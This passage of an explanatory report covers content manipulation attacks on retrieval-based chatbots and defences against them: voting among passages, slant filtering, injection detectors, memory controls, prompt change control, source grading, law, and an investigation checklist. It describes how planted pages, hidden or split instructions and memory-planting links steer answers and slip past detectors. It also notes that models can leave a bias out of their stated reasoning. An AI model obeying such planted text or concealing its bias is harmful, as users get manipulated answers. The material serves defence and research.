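| 1 | 4 | 3 of 4 | 82% |
| 2 | 3 | 3 of 3 | 51% |
| 3 | 2 | Impossible | 0% |

The scheme therefore tolerates at most two planted passages, and only when the three honest ones agree. With three planted passages it always fails, because a planted majority looks like an honest one. As Xiang and colleagues point out, even a person couldn't answer correctly from such passages alone. Fetching more passages helps only if more honest ones exist. Every page about the Apollo-9 came from its inventor, so a vote among twenty passages would have been no better than a vote among five.

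A recommendation is easier to manipulate than a yes-or-no answer. If three honest reviewers each recommend a different wristband and two planted pages both recommend a fourth, the fourth wins with two votes out of five.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method with ten passages, one of them malicious. It cut the success rate of attacks from as high as 100% to at most 15%. For about 70% of multiple-choice questions, they could also prove that the answer would stay correct whatever a single malicious passage contained, but they could prove this for only 26% to 38% of questions with short written answers. The guarantee disappeared when five of the ten passages were malicious. Answering took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as usual. The models tested are now old, but the arithmetic of the vote is the same for any model.

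*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) refines the idea. It also answers from each passage separately, then uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and breaks ties in favour of passages the search engine ranked higher. The answering model then reads those passages together, so it loses less detail than it would with keywords.

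With GPT-4o-mini and ten passages, accuracy on questions about recent news was 77% without an attack. A hidden instruction in the top-ranked passage lowered it to 49%, or to 70% with the defence in place. Without an attack, the defence lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Its mathematical guarantee holds when at most a fifth of the passages are malicious, or just under half if the contradiction checker never makes a mistake. The checker that Shen and colleagues used scores about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one.

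These tests involved false answers and injected commands, and the method is much less suited to slant. An account of a war that omits a massacre needn't contradict one that includes it, so both would stay in the set. On a disputed question, the defence can make an attack more effective. Before the wristband maker reworded one article, three passages said that sleep tracking was inaccurate and two said it was accurate. The defence would keep only the majority, so the model would read three passages against the maker before the edit and three in its favour afterwards. Without the defence, the edit would only have changed a 3–2 majority against the maker into a 3–2 majority in its favour.

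Voting therefore works best for questions with one correct answer. On a disputed question, the chatbot should say that its sources disagree and show who is behind each. Giving each owner one vote, rather than each page, also helps. The Pravda network's 97 sites would then share one vote, though only because investigators had already traced them to the same company.

### Filtering by slant

Wu and Saxena also designed BiasDef, a defence against their own attack. It measures how relevant each candidate passage is to the question and where it falls on the polarisation scale described earlier. Planted passages have to be highly relevant and lean the same way, so BiasDef looks for the relevance level at which the passages above differ most in slant from the passages below. It discards everything above that level and gives the model the most relevant passages that remain.

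The filter reduced the slant of the answers by a factor of 2.5 to 8.6, depending on the model and the questions. It removed every planted passage for more than 70% of the questions. When each question had ten planted passages, on average about one of the five passages that reached the model was planted. The filter added about half a second.

Even without an attack, the filter always discards the passages that match the question best, and the score for retrieving relevant passages fell from 0.64 to 0.56. When the best sources agree because the evidence is clear, the filter could discard them. The results also need independent confirmation, since Wu and Saxena designed both the attack and the defence and used the same polarisation score to measure success. An attacker could respond by writing milder passages, which would be harder to detect but would also shift the answers less.

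### Stopping hidden instructions

Putting markers around fetched text and tuning the model to respect them help keep data separate from commands but can't guarantee it. An operator can add an information-flow control, which labels each source as trusted or untrusted and limits what untrusted text may influence. This control works better against unwanted actions, such as sending money, than against changed answers, such as the false invoice total.

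The labels can also be wrong. Chang and colleagues describe an assistant that treats all mail from inside the company as trusted, so none of the restrictions on outsiders apply to an instruction from a dishonest insider.

Detectors scan for text that looks like an instruction. The share of attacks that got through was 27.3 percentage points lower with Ahmed and colleagues' three-layer system than with the best single-layer defence. The system wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless cases and added 61 milliseconds of delay. That error rate matters because real attacks are rare. If ten requests in 10,000 contained an injection, the system would wrongly flag about 480 of the others, so 98% of its alarms would be false even if it caught all ten attacks. A team that has to check every alarm may soon stop paying attention.

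Attackers can also avoid detection. They can write an instruction in a foreign language or a simple code that a capable model may understand but the detector can't read. They can split an instruction across two pages that are each harmless alone. Detectors are weakest against planted text that contains false claims but no instructions, as the Amazon benchmark showed.

People who review a suspicious page should look at the text the model received, because the instruction may not be visible in a browser.

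Stored notes need their own control because limits on untrusted pages no longer apply once the assistant treats a planted note as the user's own. An assistant should ask the user before saving a note, show the exact wording, and record which page or link it came from. A note from an untrusted source should remain untrusted. These requests interrupt users, who will approve them without reading if they see too many.

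Microsoft advises security teams to search email and click records for links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Its sample searches look for words such as "remember", "trusted", "authoritative" and "cite". Teams should add "always" and "from now on", which Microsoft tells users to watch for but leaves out of these searches. A match shows that somebody received or clicked such a link, but not that the assistant saved anything. The user has to check the list of saved memories to find that out.

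Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant why it recommends something. The answer may include a useful reference, but a reassuring explanation is weak evidence that the recommendation is unbiased, because models can leave a bias out of their written reasoning.

### Limiting what insiders can change

An employee who edits the system prompt bypasses all these defences, because the model is supposed to obey the prompt. The basic protection is change control, in which a second person approves each edit and a log records who changed what and when. If the operator also stores the prompt's version number with every answer, an investigator can match a shift in the answers to a particular edit.

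Reviewers can miss a harmful prompt edit if they only read it. The instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler looked harmless, and xAI said a faulty update had reintroduced them. A team can catch both harmless-looking instructions and accidental changes by asking the old and new versions the same fixed set of questions before release. Only the prompt differs between the versions, so the team has a better baseline than most investigators get. The company's owner can still overrule the reviewers.

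Publishing the system prompt, as xAI does, lets outsiders check it, but may also reveal business secrets and help attackers write instructions that fit the product. Outsiders also can't confirm that the company uses the prompt it published.

Outside auditors who can only question a model can easily miss a secret loyalty, so an audit contract should also give them access to the tuning data, the raters' guidelines and the edit history. Even then, they may miss a slant planted through examples that never mention its subject.

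A company that buys a tuned copy of an open-weight model can check it more easily by downloading the original and comparing the two models' answers to questions about people and products the supplier might want to favour.

### Who decides which sources to trust

Almost every defence against planted text requires deciding which sources to believe. Tilde relied on blacklists, the ideal test in *ReliableRAG* gives Wikipedia the maximum score, and Shen and colleagues defer to a search engine's ranking. Even a simple vote favours whoever can publish the most pages.

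Supporters of stronger source grading include NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings. It says it judges news sites on nine apolitical criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and discloses its owner. Supporters can also point out that refusing to grade sources isn't neutral, because a system that ranks pages only by similarity to the question ranks highest the pages that best copy its wording. A chatbot's summary also often omits clues that a reader would see on the open web, such as a newspaper's name or a ministry's logo.

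Opponents argue that the graders have political biases of their own. In November 2024, Brendan Carr, then a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, wrote to Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft about their dealings with NewsGuard, which he accused of helping to enforce one-sided narratives. Even if he is wrong about NewsGuard, chatbots that use the same list will all repeat its mistakes. A new or exiled outlet may get a low grade because it has no track record, while an established newspaper keeps its high grade even when it runs a disguised advertisement. A government that can influence the list can also use it to silence critics without banning them.

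Every system has to rank its sources somehow, as the supporters say, but that doesn't justify any particular list. The opponents' case is strongest against deleting text before training, because users can't see what is missing and the provider can't easily put it back. Their objections apply least to labels, which a reader who distrusts the grader can ignore. So it makes sense to label a source before demoting it, and to demote it before removing it. "Owned by the Russian state" is also a safer label than "unreliable", because anyone can check it.

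Strict grading is also easier to defend for medicines, where regulators and clinical trials provide an outside standard, than for election candidates.

Whatever the provider decides, it should publish its list and criteria and measure how the answers change when the ratings are switched off, because a secret list that favoured the provider's friends would itself be a content manipulation attack.

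### What the law covers

No law in the table bans content manipulation attacks as such. Each covers certain people and certain conduct.

| Rule | Whom it reaches | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, safety and security chapter | Providers of the most powerful models that choose to sign it | Assessing and reducing risks that include "harmful manipulation" of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
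| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Businesses that sell to consumers, and those acting for them | Hidden advertising, fake reviews and undisclosed payment for search rankings |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act and the Commission's 2024 rule on fake reviews | Businesses that sell to people in the United States, and those that write or sell fake reviews | Deceptive advertising, fake reviews, and company-run sites that pose as independent reviewers |

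The AI Act's ban has applied since February 2025. It could apply to a provider that secretly trained its model to push dangerous investments, but buying a disappointing wristband is unlikely to count as significant harm. A marketer who only publishes web pages probably doesn't supply or use the chatbot in the Act's sense, so consumer law is the better tool against them. The code of practice is voluntary, but the Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks.

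Consumer law covers selling, so it does little to stop a government from planting its account of a war. Regulators also have to identify who wrote or paid for a page, which is often the hardest part of an investigation.

### A checklist for a team that suspects steering

The steps below run roughly from the cheapest checks to the most expensive. If the answers could hurt somebody, for example by recommending the wrong medicine, the team should save the evidence and then go straight to step 9.

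1. **Save everything before changing anything.** Keep the full answers, the times, the model version, the system prompt, the text of every fetched page and the user's stored notes.
2. **Write down the suspicion.** State who would benefit and on which subjects. Choose the questions, the baseline and the main measure before collecting more answers.
3. **Check that the slant is real.** Ask each question repeatedly and include some questions on unrelated subjects. If the difference could be chance, collect more answers before accusing anyone.
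4. **Test the stored notes.** Repeat the questions in a new account or with memory switched off. If the slant disappears, read the notes and search the logs for the link or document that planted them.
5. **Test retrieval.** Remove the suspect pages and ask again. If that isn't possible, switch off web search, remembering that this removes honest pages too.
6. **Inspect the pages that made a difference.** Look for hidden instructions in the text the model received. If there are none, check who owns the pages, who paid for them and whether they copy one another.
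7. **Test the system prompt.** Restore the last version from before the slant appeared, and compare the answers. Check the edit history and any filter that runs after the model.
8. **Test the model itself.** Put the questions to an earlier version, to the original of a tuned copy, or to another product built on the same model. If the slant appears everywhere, ask the provider about its tuning and training data.
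9. **Make the smallest change that stops the harm.** Delete the note, block the page, restore the prompt or go back to an earlier model. Keep a copy of whatever was removed.
10. **Repeat the original questions.** Confirm that the slant has gone and that the fix hasn't removed honest sources or created a slant the other way.
11. **Tell the people affected.** Inform users who may have relied on the answers, the provider or operator, and a consumer regulator if a business hid its role. Describe what the tests showed separately from any belief about who was responsible.
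12. **Keep the questions.** Run them every month and after every change to the prompt, the model or the search tool.
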